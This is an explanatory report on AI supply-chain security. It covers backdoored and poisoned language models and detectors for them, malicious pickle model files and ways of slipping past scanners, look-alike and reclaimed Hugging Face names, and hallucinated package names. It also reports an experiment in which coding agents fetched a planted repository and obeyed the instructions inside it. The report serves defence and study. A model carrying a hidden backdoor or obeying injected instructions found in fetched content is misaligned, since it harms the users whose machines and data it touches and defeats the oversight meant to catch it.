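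The white-box proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed. It does not extend to language models or most other modern networks, which adjust all their weights during training. Neither proof implies that every backdoor is undetectable, since cruder methods may still leave traces.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the white-box result to networks trained by any method, and to language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling a program without changing what it does. Because the backdoored model has to pass for one from an honest developer, the result applies only where honest developers scramble their models too, and not to ordinary models with readable weights.

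### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2022 theorem rules out certain kinds of detection, but a customer may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested averaging the classifier's answers over many copies of each input, with random noise added to each copy. This neutralises a backdoor only if the input changes that trigger it are small compared with the noise. A dishonest trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to use larger changes.

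Two of the same researchers returned to the problem with new co-authors in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. They also explain why averaging a model's answers over nearby inputs fails against a malicious trainer, who can corrupt all the answers near a chosen input without noticeably reducing overall accuracy.

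Their alternative comes from an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result, which is almost certain to be correct.

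For a suspect model, the defender similarly queries random inputs from the whole population instead of the one input in question. The attacker cannot have corrupted the model's answers on many of these inputs, because the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test. The defender doesn't need to see the weights or trust the trainer.

The defender needs to know something about the task, because the answers to the random questions must determine the answer to the original one. The proofs cover tasks whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that writing text or recognising photographs has this kind of structure. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

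### Detectors for language models in 2026

Practical detectors can still be useful despite the theorem, because they look for the backdoors that attackers are known to build. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a scanner for models with public weights. The scanner does not need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, so the results are limited evidence of how well the scanner works on the largest models.

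Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

Microsoft's scanner lets a model generate text without a prompt, on the assumption that fragments of memorised poison will appear. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 generated passages was related to the trigger. The experiment tested only the sampling step, not the complete scanner, but it suggests that a trigger with many possible wordings is much harder to recover.

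*EntropyScan* (2026) reports better figures for models that process both images and text. On 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, its detector had 97.3% recall and no false positives. Each clean model had the same training settings as a backdoored counterpart, so detecting fine-tuning alone would not have separated the two groups. This is good evidence that the detector responds to the backdoors themselves, though models on a public registry vary far more than these matched pairs.

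Most evaluations use known attacks. In one set of language-model tests in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), all the poisoned models had random sentences of 5 to 20 words as triggers. *LoRAScan* (2026), which checks incoming prompts instead of whole models, was tested on 75 adapters (small add-ons that modify a language model) from a benchmark of five known attacks. A detector that does well on such tests can still miss a new kind of backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) introduced one, and BAIT, an existing scanner that searches for suspicious outputs, detected none of the affected models at its recommended setting.

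A defender can also monitor a model for signs that a backdoor is activating. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which a simple classifier used a model's internal activity to detect when hidden behaviour was about to begin. It distinguished those moments from normal operation almost perfectly, without information about the trigger, but only in models that researchers had built for the experiments.

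*BackFlush* (2026) both detects and removes backdoors. Its detector adds new backdoors to a suspect model, because a model that already has one learns others more easily. In removal tests, the original triggers, which included typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns, worked 95–99% of the time before treatment and less than 1% afterwards. Unlike the 2024 mathematical method, BackFlush offers no proof that it would work against a backdoor designed to survive it.

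## Malicious code in model files and the scanners that look for it, 2021–2026

Pickle and some other model file formats can run code during loading, so a malicious file can do damage before the model answers anything, whereas a backdoor changes the model's answers. An attacker disguises the code by offering the file as a set of weights, which most people think of as data.

### How loading a model can run code

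A program saves a model by converting the objects in its memory, such as layers, settings and tables of weights, into a sequence of bytes. This is called serialization, and rebuilding the objects from the file is called deserialization. Pickle, Python's built-in format, stores instructions for rebuilding the objects. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) explains that the loader reads these instructions one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile in which items are added and removed at the top. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the instructions tell the loader to import the class that defines the network, create an empty copy, and fill in the settings and weights. The loader returns the finished object when it reaches a stop instruction.

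One pickle instruction takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. Legitimate models depend on this instruction. A library might, for example, save a table of weights as a call to its own function for reading weights from another file. But pickle does not limit which functions a file can name, so an attacker can insert a call to a function that runs operating-system commands, and the loader will execute that call like any other.

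In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) trace public warnings about this danger back to 2011, and Python's documentation includes a warning never to load pickled data from an untrusted source. PyTorch, a leading neural-network library, still adopted pickle as its standard format in 2018. The advice was easy enough to follow when people mostly loaded files that they or their colleagues had saved, but it is harder to follow with registries, which exist so that people can load strangers' models. Joblib and dill, two other common formats, extend pickle and share the problem. Files from Keras, another neural-network library, can carry code in a custom component called a Lambda layer.

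### Lists of forbidden functions

In 2021 the security company Trail of Bits drew attention to the danger by releasing Fickling, a tool for taking apart and modifying pickle files. Other companies and developers built scanners, which read a file's instructions without running them and compare the functions it names with a list. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, uses a denylist of forbidden functions. Fickling's own safety check uses an allowlist, which permits a few functions and flags everything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, uses both.

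A denylist of this kind can never be complete. Only a few basic Python functions run commands or arbitrary code directly, but many library functions call one of these internally, and an attacker can name such a wrapper instead of the forbidden function. Maintainers can add the wrapper to the list once they learn of it, but library developers keep writing new functions. A short general allowlist, on the other hand, rejects many legitimate files, because each library needs its own functions to rebuild its models.

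A function's name also does not show what a file uses it for. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched Hugging Face for functions that attackers could misuse. The function getattr, which looks up part of an object by name, made up 91% of the results. An attacker could use it to reach a forbidden function indirectly, but the researchers found no malicious uses among more than 4,000 occurrences.

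They therefore built a detector, MalHug, that also traces data through a program's code to see how it uses suspicious functions. Reading system information or opening a network connection may be harmless, but a model file that sends the information over the connection is probably stealing it. With Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, the researchers ran MalHug for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face with 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets. They found 91 malicious models, of which 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. They also found nine malicious scripts that publishers had supplied for loading their datasets.

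Several of the models gave an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded them, and one of the newly discovered programs stole passwords and cookies from Chrome. One account had published ten malicious models labeled "for research use" with a warning not to download them, but the models still connected to outside servers when loaded.

About one model in 7,800 was malicious by this count. The true rate could be higher, because MalHug may have missed some malicious models and nobody had a complete list to check its results against. But some of the code it counted was researchers' demonstrations, which posed no direct harm.

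### When the scanner and the loader disagree

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code but that the site's scanner, PickleScan, had not flagged. ReversingLabs called the technique nullifAI. Each file began with code that gave an attacker remote control of the machine, and an error in the pickle data came soon after. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, so the error stopped it before it found the malicious code. A loader carries out each instruction as it reads it, so it ran the malicious code before reaching the error.

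ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless test files, one valid and one broken. PickleScan warned about the valid file but reported only an error for the broken one, even though loading either file ran the test code. Hugging Face removed the malicious models within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to find threats in broken files.

The two models were probably trials. They did not imitate any popular model, and their unusual compression prevented PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them. ReversingLabs thought the compression was also a likely reason PickleScan had missed them. MITRE's catalogue now lists the broken-file technique as *Corrupt AI Model*. Wiz, Checkmarx and other security companies had found many other ways to abuse pickle, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*.

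Scanners can miss dangerous files because a scanner and a loader can read the same file differently. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) attributes part of the problem to the lack of an official specification for pickle. Python comes with three programs that read the format. Two load files, and the third lists a file's instructions for inspection. Scanners generally rely on the third, while users load the model with one of the other two.

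Applegate and Kellas wrote a program that generates random pickle files, gives each one to all three readers and records any difference in outcome. It found 14 kinds of disagreement, each within ten minutes of starting a test run. Four of them could have let a malicious file past scanners. The researchers reported all of them to Python's maintainers, who had released six fixes by the time the paper appeared. New disagreements can still arise whenever someone changes a reader or writes another.

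When a scanner cannot finish reading a file, the registry must also decide whether to accept it. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on artificial files sorted into 70 malicious and 65 benign groups. ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it reached one for only 67 of the 135 groups, and 48 of the unfinished groups were malicious. If a registry accepted every file that ModelScan did not judge malicious, the scanner's recall on this test would be 31%. A second scanner, ModelAudit, flagged all 70 malicious groups but also 60 of the 65 benign ones. Many of the benign files contained custom instructions that there is some reason to flag, so ModelAudit might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary models.

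Scanners do worse against people who try to evade them. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, identified 133 functions that attackers could exploit, and 89% of them got past the best scanner tested. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (July 2026), in *ShadowPickle*, reported that one of their attacks had a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners.

### Allowing only what a library needs

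A scanner is meant to predict what a file will do, whereas a restricted loader limits what the file can do while loading by refusing any function that is not on its allowlist. The same program checks the instructions and carries them out, so the two steps can't rely on different interpretations of the file.

PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, allows only a fixed list of functions, and some models need others. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories (folders holding a model and its accompanying files) that offered their models only as pickle. The loader would have rejected at least one model in 15.4% of them. Some library developers, including those of the text-analysis library flair, turn the restriction off so that their users' models keep working. One flair model has had more than a million downloads. It is benign, but Hugging Face's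 scanner marks some of its functions as suspicious, and a careful user would have to compare those functions with flair's source code to know whether to ignore the warning.

PickleBall, a system built by Kellas and colleagues, automatically checks model files against a separate allowlist for each library. A model's training program is usually private, but the library that loads the model is public, and its source code shows what the model should contain. PickleBall starts with the class that defines the model, finds the types of object it can contain, and repeats the search on each of those types until it finds no new ones. The resulting allowlist has one list of items that a model file may import and another of functions that it may call. Across the 16 libraries in the study, the import lists had 767 to 1,816 entries and the function lists had 61 to 64.

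PickleBall's analysis sometimes misses an item that a benign model uses, such as a record of its training settings. PickleBall then loads the file with an inactive placeholder for that item, and stops with an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. Many models never use their training records again, so they load and work normally.

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with three other defences on 84 malicious and 252 benign models. One of the three was ModelTracer, which Casey and colleagues had built.

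| Defence | How it decides | Malicious models caught or blocked | Benign models flagged or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Compares the file's functions with a denylist | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches for a few suspicious system calls | 44 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permits only functions on one fixed list | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
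| PickleBall | Permits only what the model's library needs | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 |

PickleBall blocked every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the benign ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. It loaded every benign model from 11 of the 16 libraries. Of the 51 benign models it rejected, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, whose files refer to the same components by inconsistent names. PickleBall added less than 3% to loading time on average, but the researchers had to adjust the source code of five libraries by hand before its analysis would work.

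PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models in its evaluation, but none was designed to evade it. Researchers had already found 82 of them on Hugging Face with other tools, and Kellas and colleagues wrote the other two to get past other scanners. An attacker who knew PickleBall's allowlist might be able to combine permitted functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but could not rule one out.

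PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked all 84 models in this test, but Pradhan and colleagues later reported that one of their attacks got past it. Three months after that report, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote in *DITTO* that they still knew of no attack that merely combines functions on PyTorch's list. Both statements could be true if the attack exploited something other than the choice of functions, but a restricted loader is not a complete defence.

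### What scanners cover in 2026

ReversingLabs reported that Hugging Face had considered banning pickle or doing nothing, but chose to make it as safe as possible. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site checks every file in a repository for malware each time someone uploads a change. It also has its own pickle scanner and works with outside companies. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* pages describe two of their products. Protect AI's Guardian covers attacks in Keras files and other formats as well as pickle. Hugging Face explains that code in a model file is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds for signs of malicious use.

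Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports four million models scanned since the partnership began in October 2024, and lists four new detection modules. One detects archives that can write files outside the folder where a user unpacks them.

Wide coverage has not made the warnings reliable. Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's verdicts on 8,859 pickle files from repositories that were less than a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The site had labelled 5,840 of the files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Another 685 pickle files had no valid scan result. The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used getattr for an ordinary purpose. Obvious malware is probably least common in popular repositories, so the label may be more accurate elsewhere. But a third of the popular pickle files carried a warning,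 and most of those files are presumably harmless, so users have little reason to take the warnings seriously.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, addresses both the disagreement between readers and the false alarms. It uses the model's own library to find the pickle data, so it examines the same instructions a user's computer would run. It then works through them, but records any step that imports, calls or changes something sensitive instead of carrying it out. A language model then judges from this record whether those steps make sense as part of rebuilding a model, as fetching a method of an image-recognition layer does and running a string of code supplied in the file does not.

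In a test on 92 malicious and 959 benign models, DITTO caught every malicious one with an average false positive rate of 0.7%. PickleScan caught every malicious model it could scan, but its false positive rate was 28.7%. Zhao and colleagues' counts imply that about one pickle-based model in 4,800 is malicious, so 100,000 such models would include about 21 malicious ones. DITTO would also flag about 700 benign models, which a small team could review, while PickleScan would flag nearly 29,000.

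DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of its default model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mostly obvious demonstrations that did no real harm. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. Because the language model reads the attacker's file, it is also exposed to prompt injection. In a preliminary test, the researchers added text claiming that a malicious step was routine. This did not fool the default model, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

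### A format that holds only numbers

Hugging Face took a different approach in 2022 when it released safetensors, a file format for model weights. The company wanted a way to share weights that could not execute arbitrary code, according to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes the format as containing only data. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header, which lists each table of weights with its name, number type, dimensions and position. Everything after the header is raw numbers.

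Suppose the header of a safetensors file lists a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, each two bytes long. The loader reads the corresponding 33,554,432 bytes as that table. The format has no way to make the loader import or call a function, so nobody has to keep a list of forbidden functions. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure and note that it has passed independent security audits. But a safetensors file does not describe how the tables fit together into a working model, so the user's software must already contain that code or get it from somewhere else.

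Many leading language models now come in safetensors by default, and in April 2026 the format moved from Hugging Face to the PyTorch Foundation. Pickle is still in use, however. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The later count left out all the older repositories that people still use, so the two figures don't measure a fall in pickle's overall share, but the lower figure suggests that most publishers of new models now choose other formats. The exceptions include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular pickle model in the later study had 7.2 million downloads a month.

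A repository can also contain both safetensors and pickle files. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version for older software, and people who fine-tune a model sometimes add a pickle file with their training settings. The safetensors copy protects users only if their software loads it and doesn't load any of the pickle files.

Safetensors also doesn't protect against code that comes with a model in separate files. Some models need such code to load, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) examines the risks of running it. The counterfeit Privacy Filter relied on such a script, so a safer format for its weights would not have stopped it. Datasets can also include code. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues found loading scripts in 6,578 datasets, 3.7% of those they checked. These scripts ran by default when someone loaded the data, though Hugging Face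 was then planning to require the user's explicit permission first.

An attacker can also alter a model's weights. PickleBall explicitly excludes altered weights from the attacks it is meant to stop, and safetensors cannot stop them either. If an attacker retrains a model to add a backdoor and saves it in the safetensors format, the resulting file is valid.

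## Counterfeit publishers, reclaimed names and names that models invent, 2023–2026

People are much more likely to use a file of altered weights if it carries a familiar name. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT. It edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered most other questions as before. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The missing letter was the easiest clue to spot. The upload contained no malicious code for a scanner to find, and the edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark.

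A correctly spelled name can also mislead, because an attacker can take over a name that an honest publisher has given up or register one that a language model has invented.

### Look-alike publishers

Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) describes Hugging Face accounts that falsely used the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Ericsson and other companies. The security company found them while scanning more than 500,000 models, and several hosted malicious code. One posed as the Alshaya Group, a retail company. Loading its model sent the computer's environment variables, which often include keys to paid online services, to an outside server. Protect AI's ModelScan flagged the model file, but Hugging Face's own scan showed no warning.

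Another account, "facebook-llama", imitated "meta-llama", the account where Facebook's parent company Meta publishes its Llama models. One of its repositories contained Python files that contacted an outside website when someone used the model. Hugging Face gives verified companies a badge, but Protect AI noted that people easily overlook a missing badge, and that a program downloading a model by name could not check for one.

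Some of these accounts may have belonged to security testers. 5stars217, the researcher whose fake organisation had attracted genuine uploads, used malicious models in simulated attacks and to earn bug bounties. The researcher was less worried that malicious models exist, since nobody will ever run most of them, than that an attacker could easily pose as a company on Hugging Face.

In 2025, researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 Hugging Face models with those of the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 possible imitations. Of these, 10.4% had suspicious or harmful characteristics, so blocking every look-alike would have blocked nearly nine apparently harmless models for each suspicious one. The researchers also found 625 look-alikes among 219,812 datasets, and judged from a sample that 42.2% of them showed signs of deliberate impersonation. Of 127,011 organisations, 302 had look-alike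 names, and 4.8% of those showed clear malicious intent. The true numbers are probably higher, because this method would miss imitations of less popular models and new releases.

### Why spelling is a poor guide

The simplest name checks use edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of characters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. "EleuterAI" is one edit away from "EleutherAI". But an analysis cited in *typosquatting in package managers* (2025) found that only 18 of 40 past typosquats were within two edits of the real name, so a check with a two-edit limit would have missed the other 22.

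Edit distance works even worse for AI models. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, point out that a software package's name, such as "requests", often reveals little about its contents, whereas a model's name tends to list its properties. In "deberta-base-uncased", the three parts stand for the architecture, the size and a feature of the training data. Genuine variants of a model can therefore have nearly identical names. "bert-base-cased" and "bert-base-uncased" are two edits apart, but the impostor "facebook-llama" is seven edits from "meta-llama". A check with a limit of two would flag the genuine pair and miss the impostor, and raising the limit to seven would catch the impostor but also match many unrelated names.

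The same researchers built a tool that checks whether a model's name fits its architecture, and it identified the type of model with 94% accuracy. The tool could help expose a file whose architecture doesn't match its name. It would not have exposed PoisonGPT, which had the same architecture as GPT-J-6B.

In *ConfuGuard*, Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect names with similar meanings as well as similar spellings. Their system first lists popular packages and models that attackers would want to imitate; a Hugging Face model needs 1,000 downloads a week to count as popular. It then uses a language tool, trained further on about 9.1 million package names, to convert each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that places related names close together. For Hugging Face, it compares publisher and model names separately so that one publisher's many similar models don't set off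 alarms.

Edit distance recognised 80% of the name pairs in 1,239 known attacks on ordinary software registries, and the new embeddings recognised 90%. Separating attacks from innocent resemblances was harder. The researchers examined 601 packages that an earlier detector had flagged for their names but that contained no known malware. They judged 464 benign and suspected the other 137 were attacks that did not yet contain their malicious part.

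ConfuGuard therefore treats a package as less suspicious if it has a clearly different purpose from the original, shares a maintainer with it or has a long history of updates. Jiang and colleagues report that these rules reduced false positives from 77% to 13%. The 77% figure matches the share of flagged packages in their sample that were benign, so it is probably not comparable with the false positive rates of file scanners. In the system's first three months of commercial use, analysts confirmed 301 of its detections as real attacks.

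The system still uses popularity to decide which names to trust, and an attacker can fake popularity by inflating download counts. An attacker can also wait before adding malware to a package. In 32 of 240 confirmed attacks on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, the malware arrived at least five days after the package's first release, so a reviewer on the first day would have found only a confusing name.

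*AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes easily forged information, such as descriptions and version numbers, from information that is hard to forge, such as a package's creation date and release history. Its detector also compares a suspicious package with its likely target in size, file names, dependencies and code. The paper assumes that an attacker cannot reproduce a library's code and add malware without leaving traces. In the paper's tests, the detector produced 11% to 35% fewer false positives than two earlier systems, one of them ConfuGuard.

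AgentGuard covers 34 collections of software packages but not Hugging Face. Its main assumption would be weaker there, because an altered copy of a language model can have the same files and size as the original, and almost the same weights. PoisonGPT, for example, would probably have looked like a faithful copy.

A registry can also refuse confusing names at registration. Crates.io, the registry for the Rust programming language, uses a tool to detect them, and the maintainers of PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, have discussed blocking names too close to popular ones, according to *typosquatting in package managers*. On a model registry, a strict rule for model names would hinder publishers of genuine variants. A rule for publishers' names would probably cause less trouble, since few honest newcomers need a name one letter different from EleutherAI.

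### Addresses that change hands

Checking a name's spelling does not reveal whether the name has a new owner. In 2025 Unit 42 examined how attackers could exploit reclaimed names on Hugging Face, an attack it calls Model Namespace Reuse.

If a publisher deletes its account, programs that use its models stop working until an attacker recreates the page, and a developer may notice the interruption. Transferring the models to another account is more dangerous because the programs keep working. In another version of Unit 42's invented dental-imaging example, Dentalligence buys DentalAI, the company that made the model, and moves DentalAI's models to its own account. Hugging Face forwards requests for the old addresses to the new ones. DentalAI's staff then delete the old account, which frees the name, but the forwarding continues.

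An attacker now registers "DentalAI" and uploads a malicious model under the old model's name. Because the old address leads to a real page again, the forwarding stops, and every program that still uses that address receives the attacker's model. The developers of those programs have seen no error and had no reason to change their code.

Unit 42 tested the attack on two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI put a green tick beside models that Google had verified as deployable. Some of these models came from publishers whose accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with code that would give them remote control. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the isolated environment where it ran. The attack also worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained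 the same permissions as the deployed model.

Kaggle, Google's website for data scientists, also offered several models with abandoned names. On the code-sharing site GitHub, the researchers found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to such models. In some projects the old address was a default setting, so a user could download the model without typing its name.

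After receiving Unit 42's report in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models whose publishers had disappeared and blocking deployment of those models. An attacker who registered an abandoned name before the next scan might still escape notice, because the publisher would appear to exist again. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it described only Google's fix and considered the underlying problem unsolved.

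Unit 42 recommends that developers search their code for addresses that no longer work, or that forward to a new publisher although the old account is gone. It also recommends pinning versions and keeping private copies of important models. Hugging Face could prevent the attack by never releasing a name for reuse if other people's programs might still use it.

An attacker can also exploit an address that never belonged to a publisher. Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes this risk in a common Hugging Face function for loading models. The function accepts either a local folder or an address on the site, and "checkpoints/my-model" could be either. If the folder is missing, perhaps because a developer shared the code without the model, the function looks on Hugging Face for a publisher called "checkpoints".

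Many developers keep saved models in a folder with that name, and Checkmarx found that nobody had registered it on Hugging Face. Sample code from a Fortune 500 company would have downloaded and run whatever anyone who registered the name uploaded there. The company corrected the code within a day of Checkmarx's report. Checkmarx registered this name and several others to keep them from attackers and reported the problem to Hugging Face in October 2025. Other people had already taken some common folder names, though Checkmarx found no malicious activity in their accounts. Developers can avoid the confusion by setting the function to use only local files or by giving it the folder's full path.

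### Packages that do not exist

Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist in the registry. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one and wait for users to install the package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The user copies the suggested name accurately, and the registry correctly supplies the package with that name.

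Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024 invented package names. Across 576,000 generated code samples, an average of 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names, but 81% of these names were never produced by more than one model.

Churilov (2026) repeated the experiment in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Across 199,840 responses, the share of invented packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model from 2024 also had a rate of 3.6%, so the leading models had hardly improved. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between commercial and open models had closed, at least for that model.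 The models had to answer without looking anything up, and an agent that searches a registry first might do much better.

These rates depend on how researchers determine that a package does not exist. Churilov's earlier versions used old package lists and counted some correct code as mistakes, because a Python package's import name can differ from its install name. In November 2026, Churilov checked the names against the live registries in two rounds, using two methods for each registry. This lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

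All five models had 104 invented package names in common. These were fewer than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but accounted for 42% of the recommendations of nonexistent packages. An attacker who registered some of them could therefore reach users of several companies' models. Churilov suggests that models learn the same wrong names from the same web pages, or overextend the same naming conventions.

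Name-similarity checks would catch some of the 104, since 54 are one edit away from the name of a real package and 81 are within two. But PyPI and npm have about five million packages between them, so a legitimate new name may well be within two edits of an existing one.

A list of commonly invented names is more useful to a registry, which can reserve them before an attacker takes them. Four of the 104 names were already protected because they contain a namespace that belongs to an existing organisation, where no outsider can publish. PyPI bans certain names and treats some spelling variants as identical, but its security team told Churilov that 41 names on an earlier version of the list were still open to registration.

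Few people seem to be registering invented names so far. Between late April and early November 2026, packages appeared under 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%). At least one package contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and researchers and defenders also reserve names, so the number of attacks is unknown.

Churilov's list of names common to all five models was public for six months by mistake, which allowed a test of whether publishing the names encourages attackers. During that time, 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones were registered, about 1% in each case. This is only weak reassurance, because the smallest rise the main comparison could have detected was from about 1% to 10.5%.

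The models also recommended at least 23 package names that had been used for malware. For 13 of these, npm had replaced the malicious package with a harmless placeholder, which prevents another attacker from taking the name. Deleting a package does not stop models from suggesting it.

### Agents that fetch the wrong project

An agent can invent an address and download whatever is there before anyone can notice that it looks odd, as a programmer might with a suggested package. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call the resulting attack HalluSquatting. They studied requests in which the user names a GitHub project but not its owner, so the model has to supply the owner to complete the address.

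The researchers asked each of six models 100 times for the command to download each of 15 projects. For ten popular projects from 2025, the models gave a wrong address 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for five famous projects from 2018 or earlier. The older projects had probably appeared in the models' training data, whereas most of the recent ones were too new. The researchers chose the ten newer projects for being recent and popular, so these averages are not error rates for GitHub as a whole.

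In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the model named an owner that did not exist, and anyone could have registered that name. Models from all three companies in the test often assumed that the owner had the same name as the project, which makes the mistake fairly easy to predict.

Searching the web before downloading prevented most errors. In tests, when the coding agent Cursor CLI searched first, 93.4% of the addresses it produced were right, compared with 4 of 442 when it didn't. But it skipped the search about a third of the times it produced an address. Another agent, Gemini CLI, searched in about 15% of its runs, and 82% of the addresses it produced were wrong.

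Whether the agent searched depended on the model and the user's wording. When the user told Cursor CLI to download a project, a Gemini model searched 99% of the time and a Claude model 21%. When the user asked for the command instead, the Gemini model searched 2% of the time and the Claude model 49%. Users are unlikely to know which phrasing is safer for their model. Search also failed about half the time for one project that shared its name with others.

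To test the whole attack, Spira and colleagues registered an owner name that models often invented and uploaded a project containing instructions for agents. They tried it on six coding assistants, 20 times for each type of instruction. The assistants downloaded the project in 35% to 100% of the attempts and did what the researchers wanted in 20% to 65%. The content of the instructions never caused an assistant to refuse.

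Agents made similar mistakes with skills. The researchers asked OpenClaw to install 14 skills from ClawHub by their displayed names, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts, the agent chose an address that nobody had registered. Sometimes it dropped a word, often "skill". In other cases the displayed name differed from the address, so even a user who copied the title exactly could have ended up with an attacker's skill. The researchers had picked skills whose names made such errors likely, so the failure rate across all skills is presumably lower.

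Checking that an address exists offers little protection, because the check passes as soon as an attacker registers the name. Giving the agent the complete address means it doesn't have to guess. A registry could also reserve the most likely wrong versions of popular names, or require a skill's displayed name to match its address.

### The counterfeit Privacy Filter, May 2026

The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter combined a misleading name with most of the other disguises available on a registry. OpenAI had released the real model in late April 2026 to find and remove personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). A new release is convenient to imitate because people are looking for it and do not yet know where to find it. The copy's recent creation date would not have seemed suspicious either.

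The counterfeit's address was Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which differed from the original only in the namespace. "Open-OSS" is four edits away from "openai", so a check with a limit of two edits would miss it. The name was also plausible, because "OSS" usually stands for open-source software and OpenAI had used the same letters in the name of its gpt-oss models.

The copied page linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The one important difference HiddenLayer found was that the copy told users to download the repository and run a script themselves. After its decoy code, the script called a function whose name suggested that it checked the files' integrity. This function turned off a security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing page and ran it in a hidden window. The attack worked only on Windows. On other systems, or if anything went wrong, it failed without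 showing the user an error.

The command downloaded a second script from a web address that resembled that of a service for analysing cryptocurrency transactions. That script sought administrator rights and set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the file it was about to download. It started this file through a scheduled task named after the updater for Microsoft's Edge browser and deleted the task seconds later.

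The final program looked for signs that an analyst was watching it. It collected browser passwords and cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets, saved logins for other computers and screenshots. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password stored on it.

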